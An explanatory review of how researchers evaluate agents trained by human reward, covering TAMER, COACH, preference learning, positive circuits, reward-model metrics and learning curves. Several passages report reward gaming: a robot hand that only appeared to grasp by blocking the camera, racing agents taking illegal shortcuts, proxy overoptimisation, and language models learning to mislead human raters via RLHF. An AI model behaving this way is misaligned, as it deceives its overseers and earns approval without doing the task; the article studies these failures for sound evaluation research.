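# Evaluating learning agents trained by humans: experimental methods and metrics

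## What does it mean to train an agent by human reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns by trial and error to collect a high numerical score. Normally a programmer writes the rule that sets the score, but since the early 2000s some researchers have let a person supply it instead. This person, the trainer, watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval, or says which of two recorded behaviours is better, and the agent adjusts what it does. People who cannot program can teach an agent this way, and nobody has to write a formula for something like good driving. An agent with an attentive trainer may also make far fewer serious mistakes. Developers use comparisons between recorded behaviours to tune chatbots, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

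Researchers cannot use the methods of ordinary reinforcement learning unchanged to judge whether training by human reward has succeeded. The reasons come from how this kind of training works, which this section explains first.

### Ordinary reinforcement learning, with a car in a valley

Mountain Car is a standard test problem in which a car sits between two hills and must reach the top of the right-hand one. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, even at full throttle, so the car has to back up the left slope first to build momentum.

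At each time step the agent receives the *state*, here the car's position and velocity, and picks an *action*: accelerate left, accelerate right or coast. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A decent policy is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving. An *episode* runs from a start near the bottom of the valley until the car reaches the top. The *task reward* is −1 for every step, so a car that needs 120 steps scores −120 and a quicker one scores closer to zero.

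An ordinary agent tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come, in which distant rewards usually count for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, a reward far in the future counts as much as the next one, while at γ = 0 only the next reward counts and researchers call the agent myopic. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows policy π from then on. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if it follows π from state *s* onward.

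The return makes Mountain Car hard because every step gives the same reward of −1, whether or not the push helped. Until the car first reaches the top, the agent has no way to distinguish good pushes from bad ones. Afterwards, it must still work out which of a hundred or more pushes helped the car get there.

### TAMER, step by step

*TAMER: Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2008) introduced an algorithm that avoids most of this difficulty by relying on the trainer's judgement. Someone who sees the car roll backwards up the left slope knows that this will help later and can approve of it at once. Because the trainer has already weighed the long-term consequences, the agent doesn't need to add up future human reward. It uses supervised learning, which fits a function to labelled examples, to build a reward model, $\hat H(s,a)$, that predicts the reward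 the trainer would give for each action in each state. It then takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

The 2008 version played Tetris, where a trainer has time to judge one move before the next. In Mountain Car, steps come about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a trainer to judge each one separately. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) therefore added a way to spread the feedback from each press over several recent steps. The agent repeats the following loop at every time step.

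At each step, the agent first adds up the trainer's key presses since the previous step, counting one key as +1 and the other as −1. If this sum, *h*, is zero, the agent leaves its reward model unchanged. It does not treat silence as a neutral rating, because the trainer may be distracted or may have left satisfied.

If *h* is not zero, the agent has to settle which of its recent actions the trainer meant. Knox and Stone treat the delay between an action and the press as a random quantity with probability density *p*. Take a step that began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it. Its credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to that step:

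$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} p(x)\,dx$$

The credits add up to one. For Mountain Car they took *p* to be uniform between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, since they assumed people cannot respond in less than 0.2 seconds. Suppose a press arrives just as a step ends. That step covers only the last 0.15 seconds, so it gets no credit. The step before it overlaps the window for 0.1 seconds and gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each.

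Next comes the update. Each pair of state and action has a vector of features φ, which in Mountain Car are bell-shaped bumps spread over the plane of positions and velocities, and the reward model's prediction is a weighted sum **w**·φ. The agent blends the features of the recent steps in proportion to their credit, compares its prediction for the blend with what the trainer gave, and shifts the weights to shrink the gap:

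$$\bar\phi = \sum_i c_i\,\phi_i, \qquad \mathbf w \leftarrow \mathbf w + \alpha\,(h - \mathbf w\cdot\bar\phi)\,\bar\phi$$

Here α is a small step size. Neighbouring states share bumps, so one press also changes the predictions for states that the trainer has not judged yet. A press of +1 raises a prediction of 0.2 but lowers a prediction of 3, which causes a problem discussed below.

Finally, at each step, the agent computes $\hat H$ for all three actions in the current state and takes the action with the highest value. It does not explore at random. If the car keeps pushing right to no effect, the trainer's disapproval eventually lowers $\hat H$ for that action below another action's, and the car tries something else. The reward model's predictions don't have to be accurate, as long as they rank the actions correctly.

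This training loop does not use the task reward of −1 per step, but lay trainers still produced usable Mountain Car and Tetris agents within a few episodes.

### Other meanings for the same press

TAMER rests on a guess about what people mean when they press a key, and other algorithms rest on other guesses.

The most obvious interpretation is that human reward works like task reward, so the agent should maximise its sum. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found that all the earlier projects discounted the future unusually heavily, a pattern nobody had remarked on before. Several used a γ of 0.7 or 0.75, whereas programmed rewards are rarely used with a γ below 0.9. Knox and Stone's explanation is that people tend to give more approval than disapproval. If a car earns approval for every good swing up a hill, and reaching the top ends the episode,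 then an agent that sums reward over a long horizon does best to keep swinging forever. They call such loops positive circuits, and 86.6% of their trainers created them in a grid-world task.

A low γ removes the incentive, and TAMER is the limiting case of γ = 0. But the trainer then has to micromanage, because a myopic reward model can represent a policy but not the goal behind it. Knox and Stone got long-horizon learning to work at γ = 0.99 by making the task a continuing one, in which an agent that reaches the goal returns to the start and continues to receive reward. Summing human reward can therefore work, depending on how the designer frames the task.

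MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, attacked a different premise, namely that a trainer's verdict on an action stays the same however well the agent is doing. In an online experiment with a virtual dog they found that it does not. They propose to take a press as a comment on the current policy, and more exactly as an estimate of the advantage:

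$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the agent would do on average. Suppose a car always pushes right and gets nowhere. If coasting would improve on that, it earns approval. Once the car has learned to rock back and forth, coasting at the same spot is worse than its usual behavior and earns disapproval. When the agent reliably takes the best action, that action's advantage is zero, and the trainer can stop giving feedback.

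Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), has no reward model. It nudges the parameters θ of the policy directly, where *f* is the trainer's feedback:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}\,f$$

Approval makes an action more likely and disapproval makes it less likely. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, COACH applies each feedback press to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that one.

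MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated the difference between TAMER and COACH on a wheeled robot. Using TAMER, they taught it to stay put when it saw a ball, giving many rapid rewards, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. Faced with both objects, the robot correctly stayed. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove off. That single reward was smaller than the reward model's prediction for staying, so it lowered the prediction below the one for driving. Under COACH, any approval for staying makes the robot more likely to stay. They designed the scenario to expose TAMER's fault, and a co-author did the training, so the demonstration shows that the problem can occur but provides little evidence of how often it does. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) finds that COACH can also behave sub-optimally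 under each of three kinds of feedback, including the advantage feedback it was designed for, and proves that a modified version converges for all three.

A press might also mean simply "that was the right action" or "that was the wrong one". In 2013 Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, built an algorithm on this reading. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action in some state, and let *C* be the probability that a label is correct. The probability that the action is optimal, judged from its own labels alone, is then

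$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With *C* = 0.8, one net "right" label gives a probability of 0.8, and two give about 0.94. With *C* = 0.5, the labels carry no information, however many there are. The agent also receives task reward, and it multiplies the probabilities from the labels by those from its own experience. The method's weakness is that a trainer who approves of a second-best action because it is progress, which COACH allows for, gives the agent a wrong label.

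Trainers can also drop the running commentary and compare. Christiano and colleagues did this in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), where a person looks at two short clips of the agent and says which is better. The usual assumption, which the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) sets out, is that the probability of preferring a clip σ depends exponentially on the reward summed over it:

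$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\sum r(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\sum r(\sigma^1)} + e^{\sum r(\sigma^2)}}$$

The agent fits a reward model *r* that makes the trainer's actual choices likely, then maximises its return under *r* in the ordinary way. The trainer only has to say which of two swings of the car is better, not how good each one is. The clips last one or two seconds, and labels can be sparse. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, put the amount of feedback at as little as 1% of the agent's actions. Some recent work skips the reward model. *SP3O* (2026), for instance, describes a method that uses the preferences to estimate the difference in return between two clips, then updates the policy from that estimate.

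Which reading is correct is an empirical question that may have no single answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that the kind of feedback people give can vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions. They also cite simulations by MacGlashan's group in which convergence depended critically on whether the feedback was the kind the algorithm assumed.

### Why evaluation is harder than usual

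A poor result can therefore come from a bad learning rule, or from a good rule used with trainers who meant something different by their presses than the rule assumes. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not have this ambiguity.

An agent trained by human reward optimises one quantity, but researchers judge it by another. An ordinary Mountain Car agent maximises task reward and is judged by it. A TAMER agent maximises predicted approval, while the experimenter still wants to know how fast the car gets up the hill. Knox and Stone therefore separate the learning objective from the task objective. The car that swings forever does very well on the first and fails the second. Under a well-known theorem, adding guidance to the task reward in a certain form leaves the best policy unchanged. But as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*,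 the theorem doesn't apply to TAMER, which replaces task reward with human reward, or to COACH and policy shaping, which act on the policy. Researchers therefore have to measure the policy these methods produce. Where no task score exists, Christiano and colleagues concede that they can only judge the behaviour qualitatively.

The trainer also adapts to the agent. In 2009, Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, though they had not tested this. People also adjust to the interface and the learning algorithm. This adaptation makes recorded feedback risky to reuse. For part of their later study, Knox and Stone took reward models from nineteen old TAMER sessions and used them to train new agents under various discount factors. The original trainers had watched a myopic agent and might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one. Knox and Stone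 noted this possible bias, and in their grid-world experiments they had people train each version live.

Researchers also cannot exactly rerun a session with a human trainer. With a programmed reward and a fixed random seed, they can repeat a simulated run and change one thing at a time. A trainer who returns for a second run has learned from the first, which is why Knox and Stone treated the first Mountain Car run as practice. A new trainer would not reproduce the session either, because that person's early feedback would lead the car into different states, leaving them with different behaviour to judge.

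All this would matter less if training sessions took little of people's time. To tune the ordinary agent that they compared with TAMER, Knox and Stone searched over its parameters for fifty or more rounds, and volunteers probably wouldn't sit through the equivalent. Griffith and colleagues averaged each of their learning curves over 500 runs of 300 episodes, which was feasible only because a program stood in for the trainer. For TAMER on Mountain Car, nineteen people each trained three agents, for twenty episodes per agent. An evaluation also has to count the trainer's effort. Christiano and colleagues include it in their aim, which is to produce behaviour that the human prefers with as few queries to the human as possible. Two agents that earn the same task reward can differ a good deal by that standard.

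## What counts as success when the agent never sees the task's own score?

An agent can win its trainer's approval and still fail at the task, so an evaluation needs a measure of success other than the reward the agent collected. Researchers use four such measures, and an agent can do well by one and badly by another. They can write a score for the task, explain the goal to the trainer and hide the score from the agent. They can ask the trainer whether the agent now does what he or she wanted. They can count how many different behaviours one algorithm can learn when only the feedback changes. Or they can evaluate the reward model instead of the agent's behaviour, by checking how closely the model agrees with a reference such as new human judgements.

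### A score that only the experimenter uses

Knox and Stone used a grid world in which a simulated robot starts in a maze of 30 cells and needs at least 19 moves to reach the goal. They recruited trainers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and asked them to teach the robot to "find the water as fast as possible". The trainers decided how to reward the robot. The agent received only their key presses, while the experimenters counted its steps and noted whether it reached the goal five times within 300 steps. Because the trainers and experimenters had the same goal, a bad score points to the learning method or the way people use it, rather than to a disagreement about what the robot should do.

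This arrangement exposed the positive circuits described earlier, and a small calculation shows how strong their pull can be. Take a loop of moves that earns an average of 0.5 per step, the figure in Knox and Stone's own illustration. At γ = 0.99, going round it forever is worth

$$0.5 \times (1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.5}{1-0.99} = 50$$

Now suppose the trainer is twice as generous along the correct route and gives 1 for each of the 19 moves. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and the reward stops with it, so the route is worth only

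$$\frac{1-0.99^{19}}{1-0.99} \approx 17.4$$

An agent that maximises its return will choose the loop unless the trainer adds about 39 presses of approval on the final move. At γ = 0.9, however, the loop is worth 5 and the route about 8.6, so the agent heads for the goal. With these numbers, the choice switches at a γ of roughly 0.964.

Knox and Stone first looked for this effect in Mountain Car, using nineteen reward models saved from old TAMER sessions. They trained new agents on each model for 4,000 episodes at a range of discount factors (γ), with each episode capped at 400 steps. All nineteen models led to the worst possible task score at γ = 1, and eighteen did at γ = 0.99. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so judging agents by accumulated reward would have favored the ones that failed the task.

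They then ran the grid world with live trainers, ten for each of five discount factors, and kept 42 after exclusions. Fewer agents succeeded as γ rose. Significantly more agents reached the goal five times at γ = 0 than at γ = 1, even with groups this small (p = 0.0006), but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant. After training, 35 of the 42 reward models (83.3%) contained at least one positive circuit; the 86.6% given earlier comes from the article's preview of its results. Agents that never reached the goal had received more approval, relative to disapproval, than the others trained at the same discount factor.

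The remedy was the continuing task described earlier. In the example above, the correct route then gives a reward of 1 per step forever, which is worth 100 at γ = 0.99, compared with 50 for the loop. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a continuing task, so it no longer matters how generous a trainer is overall. When Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with a continuing task and 107 trainers after exclusions, success no longer fell as γ rose towards 1. The group at γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success, though it did not differ significantly from the groups with lower discount factors.

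Several discount factors looked about equally good by the hidden score, but two further tests, which took agents off the training route, separated them. Knox and Stone took the agents that had reached the goal five times and started them from ten cells off the best route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents found the goal from every one of those cells, and agents with lower discount factors managed it less often. Knox and Stone also blocked the usual route near the goal. Nine of the 19 agents at γ = 0.99 found a way round, as did one each at 0.9 and 1, and none below 0.9. The far-sighted agents had apparently learned where the goal was, while the myopic ones had mostly learned a sequence of moves. Knox and Stone acknowledge that agents with different discount factors may also have visited the ten starting cells more or less often during training.

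The task score also depends on both the learning objective and how well the agent pursues it, so an agent with a bad objective can score well because it pursues that objective poorly. The agents in these experiments recomputed the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step, so they pursued their objective almost perfectly. When Knox and Stone switched to an algorithm that mostly updates nearby cells, as an agent in a large world would have to, the median time to the first goal rose from 70 steps to 250, even in the continuing task. But when they added a pit that also ended the episode, the weaker algorithm did better than the stronger one in the episodic version. They suspect that it was worse at finding the loops.

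My main reservation about hidden task reward is that if someone can write a task's score, the agent didn't need a human trainer. This would apply to any laboratory task with a clear score.

When a goal is hard to express as a formula, the hidden score is only a stand-in for it. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model wrote reward functions for a racing agent while a person commented on the driving of each round's best agent. The goal was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Finishing position alone could not measure this, because some agents gained places by taking illegal shortcuts. The researchers therefore measured the time each agent spent touching other cars and the time it spent off the track, and moved it to last place if either figure exceeded the worst among five copies of GT Sophy, an existing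 superhuman agent. All ten final agents stayed within these limits when a person gave the comments, compared with three of ten when a language model did. The researchers acknowledge that the test favours GT Sophy, which always passes because its own driving set the limits.

### The trainer's own verdict

When the trainer alone decides what the agent should do, the obvious way to measure success is to ask the trainer. This needs no formula, and it covers goals like sportsmanship. But the trainer judges only what is visible, and the agent learns from that judgement. In 2017 OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people watching sincerely approved, so counting approvals would have recorded a success. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding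 visual cues that made depth easier to see.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether trainers can tell that their own feedback helped. They recruited 280 online participants and used a game in which an agent collects coloured balls and avoids lava. In each of five rounds, the participant watched the agent, marked the moves they would have made differently, and received a new policy. The system chose this policy from six trained beforehand, picking one that agreed best with the participant's corrections. The agent therefore did not learn live, which makes the study less realistic, but the researchers could score the old and new policies exactly on 18 boards and use those scores to check each participant's judgement of whether the new policy was better.

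One group of participants got every update automatically. In that group, 74% of the updates raised the score on the board where the participant had given feedback, but only 65% raised the average over all 18 boards. The other participants compared the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. Some watched them on the board they had just corrected, some on a random board, and some on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

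The choice of board mattered most when an update had made the agent worse overall. Participants who saw the high-contrast board picked the better policy 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0%, which is below chance, for those who saw the original feedback board. Solomon and colleagues attributed this to a habit of assuming that feedback helps, even though they had told all participants that updates could do harm. Another possible explanation is that some updates improved play on the feedback board but worsened it elsewhere, so people who saw only that board may have judged it correctly. Consistent with this, when an update did help on the feedback board, participants who saw that board recognised the improvement 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the high-contrast group.

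Satisfaction ratings would not have revealed any of this. The three groups gave similar average ratings, and people who had seen the original board were the most likely to say they could see how their feedback had changed the agent. A trainer's judgment is more informative when it concerns situations the trainer did not use for teaching, but those situations are harder to choose well without a score. Solomon and colleagues used the game's score to find their high-contrast boards, so a designer without one would need another method, perhaps looking for places where the two policies act differently.

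### Five behaviours for one robot

When an agent is trained on only one target behaviour, its success could come from the algorithm rather than the trainer's feedback. For example, an algorithm that tends to keep a car swinging between two hills would look excellent if swinging were the goal. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, guarded against this by teaching several behaviours to Nexi, a wheeled social robot that learned with TAMER. Nexi sensed the distance and angle to an object that the trainer could move, and chose between turning left, turning right, moving forward and staying still.

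| Behaviour | What Nexi should do | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Turn to the object, approach it and stop close by | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach and stop about two feet away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces the opposite direction | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
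| Magnetic control | Move as if an object behind it were pushing it away | 7.3 | 16.4 |

"Go to" and "look away" are close to opposites, so no built-in tendency of the algorithm could explain both. The criterion's main strength is that it can rule out this explanation with only a few behaviours, provided they require conflicting actions.

The evidence is also thin because the first author, who knew the algorithm intimately, did all the training. Knox and colleagues also report training times and maps of the learned reward models but no score for how well Nexi performed each behaviour. Some earlier sessions failed, most often because the object had left the range of the motion-capture cameras without the trainer noticing. After the researchers added an alarm for this, he taught the last four behaviours in consecutive sessions. By then he also had a better teaching strategy and an extra half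 day of practice, so the drop in training time from 27 minutes to under ten is weak evidence of which behaviours are easier.

The number five also depends on how finely one distinguishes behaviours. All five map the same two measurements to the same four actions, and the first two differ mainly in where the robot stops. Nexi's success in learning them shows flexibility within a narrow family of behaviours, but it does not show that the same method could teach the robot to open a door.

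### Agreement between the reward model and a reference

The remaining criterion concerns the agent's internals, and its simplest version is held-out agreement. Researchers fit the reward model to some of the preference labels, then count how often it picks the same clip as the person did on the rest. Guessing gets 50%. The highest achievable score is harder to determine because people disagree with each other. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* had ten people who knew the game compare pairs of driving agents, and they agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. A vision-language model, which judged from video and driving data, agreed with them 74.1% of the time. The paper treats the human figure as an upper bound, but a model could exceed it by predicting the majority view. For example, if each person independently departs from the majority 12% of the time, two people agree on about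 79% of pairs, while a model that always gives the majority view agrees with each of them on 88%.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this kind of count into a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks some recorded behaviours, and the reward function under test ranks the same ones by return. If *P* is the number of pairs that both put in the same order and *Q* the number that they put in opposite orders, then

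$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where $X_0$ counts the pairs tied only under the reward function and $Y_0$ those tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 to 1, and without ties it is just twice the agreement rate minus one.

In their driving example, a reward function gives a return of 10 to a safe trip, 0 to a car that stays parked and −50 to a crash. A driver who arrives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks this driver above the parked car. Most people would rank the parked car higher. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so σ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

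To test whether the coefficient is useful, Muslimani and colleagues asked eleven reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid-world task. The practitioners chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. However, the "expert" ranking used to compute the coefficient came from the task's own score, so the study shows that the coefficient helps people recover a score that somebody already had.

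*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the intended use. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. Eleven new practitioners then tuned eight reward weights to match a sample of those judgements. Agents trained on the resulting rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of test landings if the practitioner had seen the coefficient, and in 20% if not. The size of that gap is very uncertain, because one group had six people and the other five, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points.

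The number of labels matters too. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, the coefficient needed about 100 labels to predict clearly better than chance which of two trained agents the vision-language model would prefer. In the main experiments, the researchers had collected at most 40, ten per round for up to four rounds. They had used the coefficient to discard bad reward functions before training, and they concluded that it had probably contributed little.

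If a reference reward function exists, researchers can compare the two functions directly. Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance for this called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which requires no policy training. The difficulty it addresses is that reward functions with very different numbers can call for the same behaviour. Doubling every reward changes nothing that matters. Neither does shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′*, where Φ is any function of the state. EPIC therefore begins by putting each reward function into a standard form, which *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) gives as

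$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here *S*, *S′* and *A* are states and an action drawn independently at random. If *R* contains a shaping term, the $-\gamma\Phi(s')$ and $+\Phi(s)$ from the expectation remove it, and the remaining averages of Φ cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised functions and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Two reward functions that rank behaviour identically can therefore have a distance of 0 even when their values differ. Uncorrelated functions have a distance of about 0.71, and exact opposites have a distance of 1.

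Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance between two reward functions limits how much an agent can lose by optimising one when the other is correct. They also found that a learned reward model's distance from the true reward predicted the return of policies trained on it, even in new environments. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises the most serious objection. EPIC draws the two states in a transition independently, so it evaluates the reward model on transitions that were absent from its training data, where its outputs are unreliable. In Mountain Car, for example, some of those transitions would take the car from the valley floor to the hilltop in one step. EPIC also needs a true reward for comparison, which projects with human trainers usually lack.

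An excellent match does not guarantee a good policy. Knox and Stone's nineteen Mountain Car models show this most clearly, because each model stayed fixed while the discount factor changed. Its agreement with the trainer's presses was therefore the same whether the car climbed the hill or swung back and forth forever. In the driving example, if the agent cannot drive without a one-in-ten chance of crashing, the one wrong pair out of six determines whether it drives at all.

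A poor match between reward functions doesn't prove much either. The Gran Turismo researchers measured how closely each generated reward function correlated with the one human designers had written for GT Sophy. That correlation had almost no relationship to how well the resulting agents raced (its correlation with finishing place was −0.177). The agents had trained only briefly at that stage, but three of the ten final agents still beat GT Sophy.

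A more serious problem is that any such comparison averages over a fixed set of situations, while a trained agent moves towards the ones where the reward model's prediction is highest, including some where the prediction is high because it is wrong.

### Language models: when the proxy and the quality part

A chatbot has no lap time or step count, so developers who train one with human feedback usually watch the reward model's score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) studied how long that score remains a guide to quality. Having people rate every version of a model was too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised the language model against a proxy and tracked both scores. In one set of experiments, they varied only the size of the proxy,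 keeping the language model at 1.2 billion parameters and the proxy's training data at 90,000 examples.

They plotted the scores against the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The gold score rose and then declined, while the proxy score appeared to go on growing. For reinforcement learning, the gold curve follows a formula that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) restates as

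$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The whole gain has vanished at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 times as far out, whatever the constants. A developer who reports only the proxy score could be anywhere on this curve. Since the constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, Gao and colleagues could also predict how high the gold score would peak for proxies of different sizes.

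The 2024 study found the same rise and fall in methods that skip the separate reward model, using GPT-4's choices between answers as a proxy for true quality. The formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape. It is less clear how the safe distance depends on the amount of human data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of preference labels without identifying an explicit law for its effect.

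All of this relies on a program or another language model to judge quality. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) instead used question answering and programming tasks with checkable answers, and measured separately whether human evaluators approved of an answer and whether it was correct. They could then compute the false positive rate, which is how often people approve of wrong answers and requires both measurements.

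They also ran a control that most projects cannot. They replaced the imperfect training reward with correctness and had human evaluators judge answers to a random 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness went up, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Approval and false positives both increased much less than under the ordinary training reward. On the question-answering task, the model had learned to give the right answer without learning to explain it, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. Approval can therefore underrate a model as well as overrate it, and readers cannot tell which has happened if an evaluation reports approval alone.

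### Making human judgement repeatable

Many tasks have no automatic check for correctness, so human judgement is the only standard. Judging agents live is slow and noisy, partly because each person gives the agent different instructions. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) introduces DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite, which was built to hold the situation constant. The suite tests agents that answer questions and follow spoken-style requests, such as touching a particular candle, in a simulated 3D room.

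The researchers first collect scenarios from recorded human interactions. To test an agent, they replay the opening of a scenario up to a chosen point, including the instruction, and then hand over control for a fixed time. Human raters later watch the recording and mark it as a success or a failure, and the agent's score is the proportion of scenarios marked as successes. Every agent faces the same openings, and researchers can gather more attempts or more raters per scenario to get a less noisy score. Across a range of agents, the ranking from this method had a correlation of 0.81 with the ranking from live interaction, higher than that of the less laborious substitutes Abramson and colleagues compared it with.

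More attempts reduce the noise within a scenario, but they cannot correct for a poor choice of scenarios. The raters still judge from a recording, so an agent that only appears to grasp an object could pass here too.

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), every agent attempted each of 162 scenarios ten times, and human raters scored the resulting 1,620 recordings per agent. Agents trained first to imitate people and then from human feedback scored significantly better than agents trained only to imitate, including some with more than twice as many parameters. Agents trained on six scripted tasks, for which programmers had written an exact reward, scored poorly with the raters, presumably because those tasks did not prepare them for the variety of things people ask.

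## How is learning speed separated from the quality of the final policy?

Researchers have to decide when to measure an agent's performance as well as how. One agent may become usable after ten minutes of training and then stop improving, while another learns more slowly but eventually performs better. Which agent is more useful depends on how much time the trainer has. A single score cannot show both learning speed and final performance, so researchers plot a learning curve, which shows performance against the amount of training, and take several numbers from it.

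### Six measures and a worked example

Let $J(t)$ be the expected score of the agent's policy after an amount *t* of training, $J_0(t)$ the same quantity for a comparison agent, and *T* the amount of training at the end of the run.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Initial advantage, or jumpstart | $J(0) - J_0(0)$ |
| Time to threshold θ | $T_\theta = \min\{t : J(t) \ge \theta\}$ |
| Cumulative reward, or area under the curve | $\int_0^T J(t)\,dt$ |
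| Final performance | $J(T)$ |
| Peak performance | $\max_{t \le T} J(t)$ |
| Loss after the peak | $\max_{t \le T} J(t) - J(T)$ |

Matthew Taylor and Peter Stone gathered the first four measures in a 2009 survey of transfer learning, the study of how knowledge gained on one task helps an agent with another. The measures also apply to agents trained by humans because a trainer is an outside source of knowledge. The last two measures matter for agents that get worse with further training. When researchers record one score per episode, the integral becomes a sum, and dividing it by the number of episodes gives the mean score.

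Suppose researchers pause training every five minutes for half an hour and test two agents, with these success rates:

| Minutes of training | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Agent B | 5% | 20% | 45% | 70% | 85% | 90% |

Nobody tested the agents before training, so the jumpstart is unknown. A's 45-point lead at five minutes could come from a better starting policy or from faster learning in those five minutes.

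A reaches a 60% threshold at the 10-minute test and B reaches it at the 20-minute test. With an 80% threshold, B reaches it at 25 minutes and A never does. Raising the threshold shifts the advantage from the agent that starts faster to the one with the better final policy, so researchers need to fix the threshold before they see the curves.

B's final performance is 90% against A's 70%, but A has the higher mean over the half hour, 65.8% against 52.5%. If both agents stay at their final performance for another 30 minutes, the means become 67.9% for A and 71.3% for B. A's total score is 80 points ahead after the first six tests, and each further test reduces that lead by 20 points, so their means are equal at 50 minutes. Once a curve has flattened, its mean moves closer to its final value as the run gets longer. The area under the curve reflects mostly speed in a short run and mostly final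 quality in a long one, so someone who sets the run length after seeing the curves can choose which agent scores higher.

### TAMER's early lead

In Tetris, speed and final quality can be several orders of magnitude apart. In their 2009 experiments, Knox and Stone had nine people train TAMER agents. Each practised for two runs, and the results come from the third. By the third game, these agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone set this beside published results for agents that learn from the game's own score:

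| Method | Lines at game 3 | Lines at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
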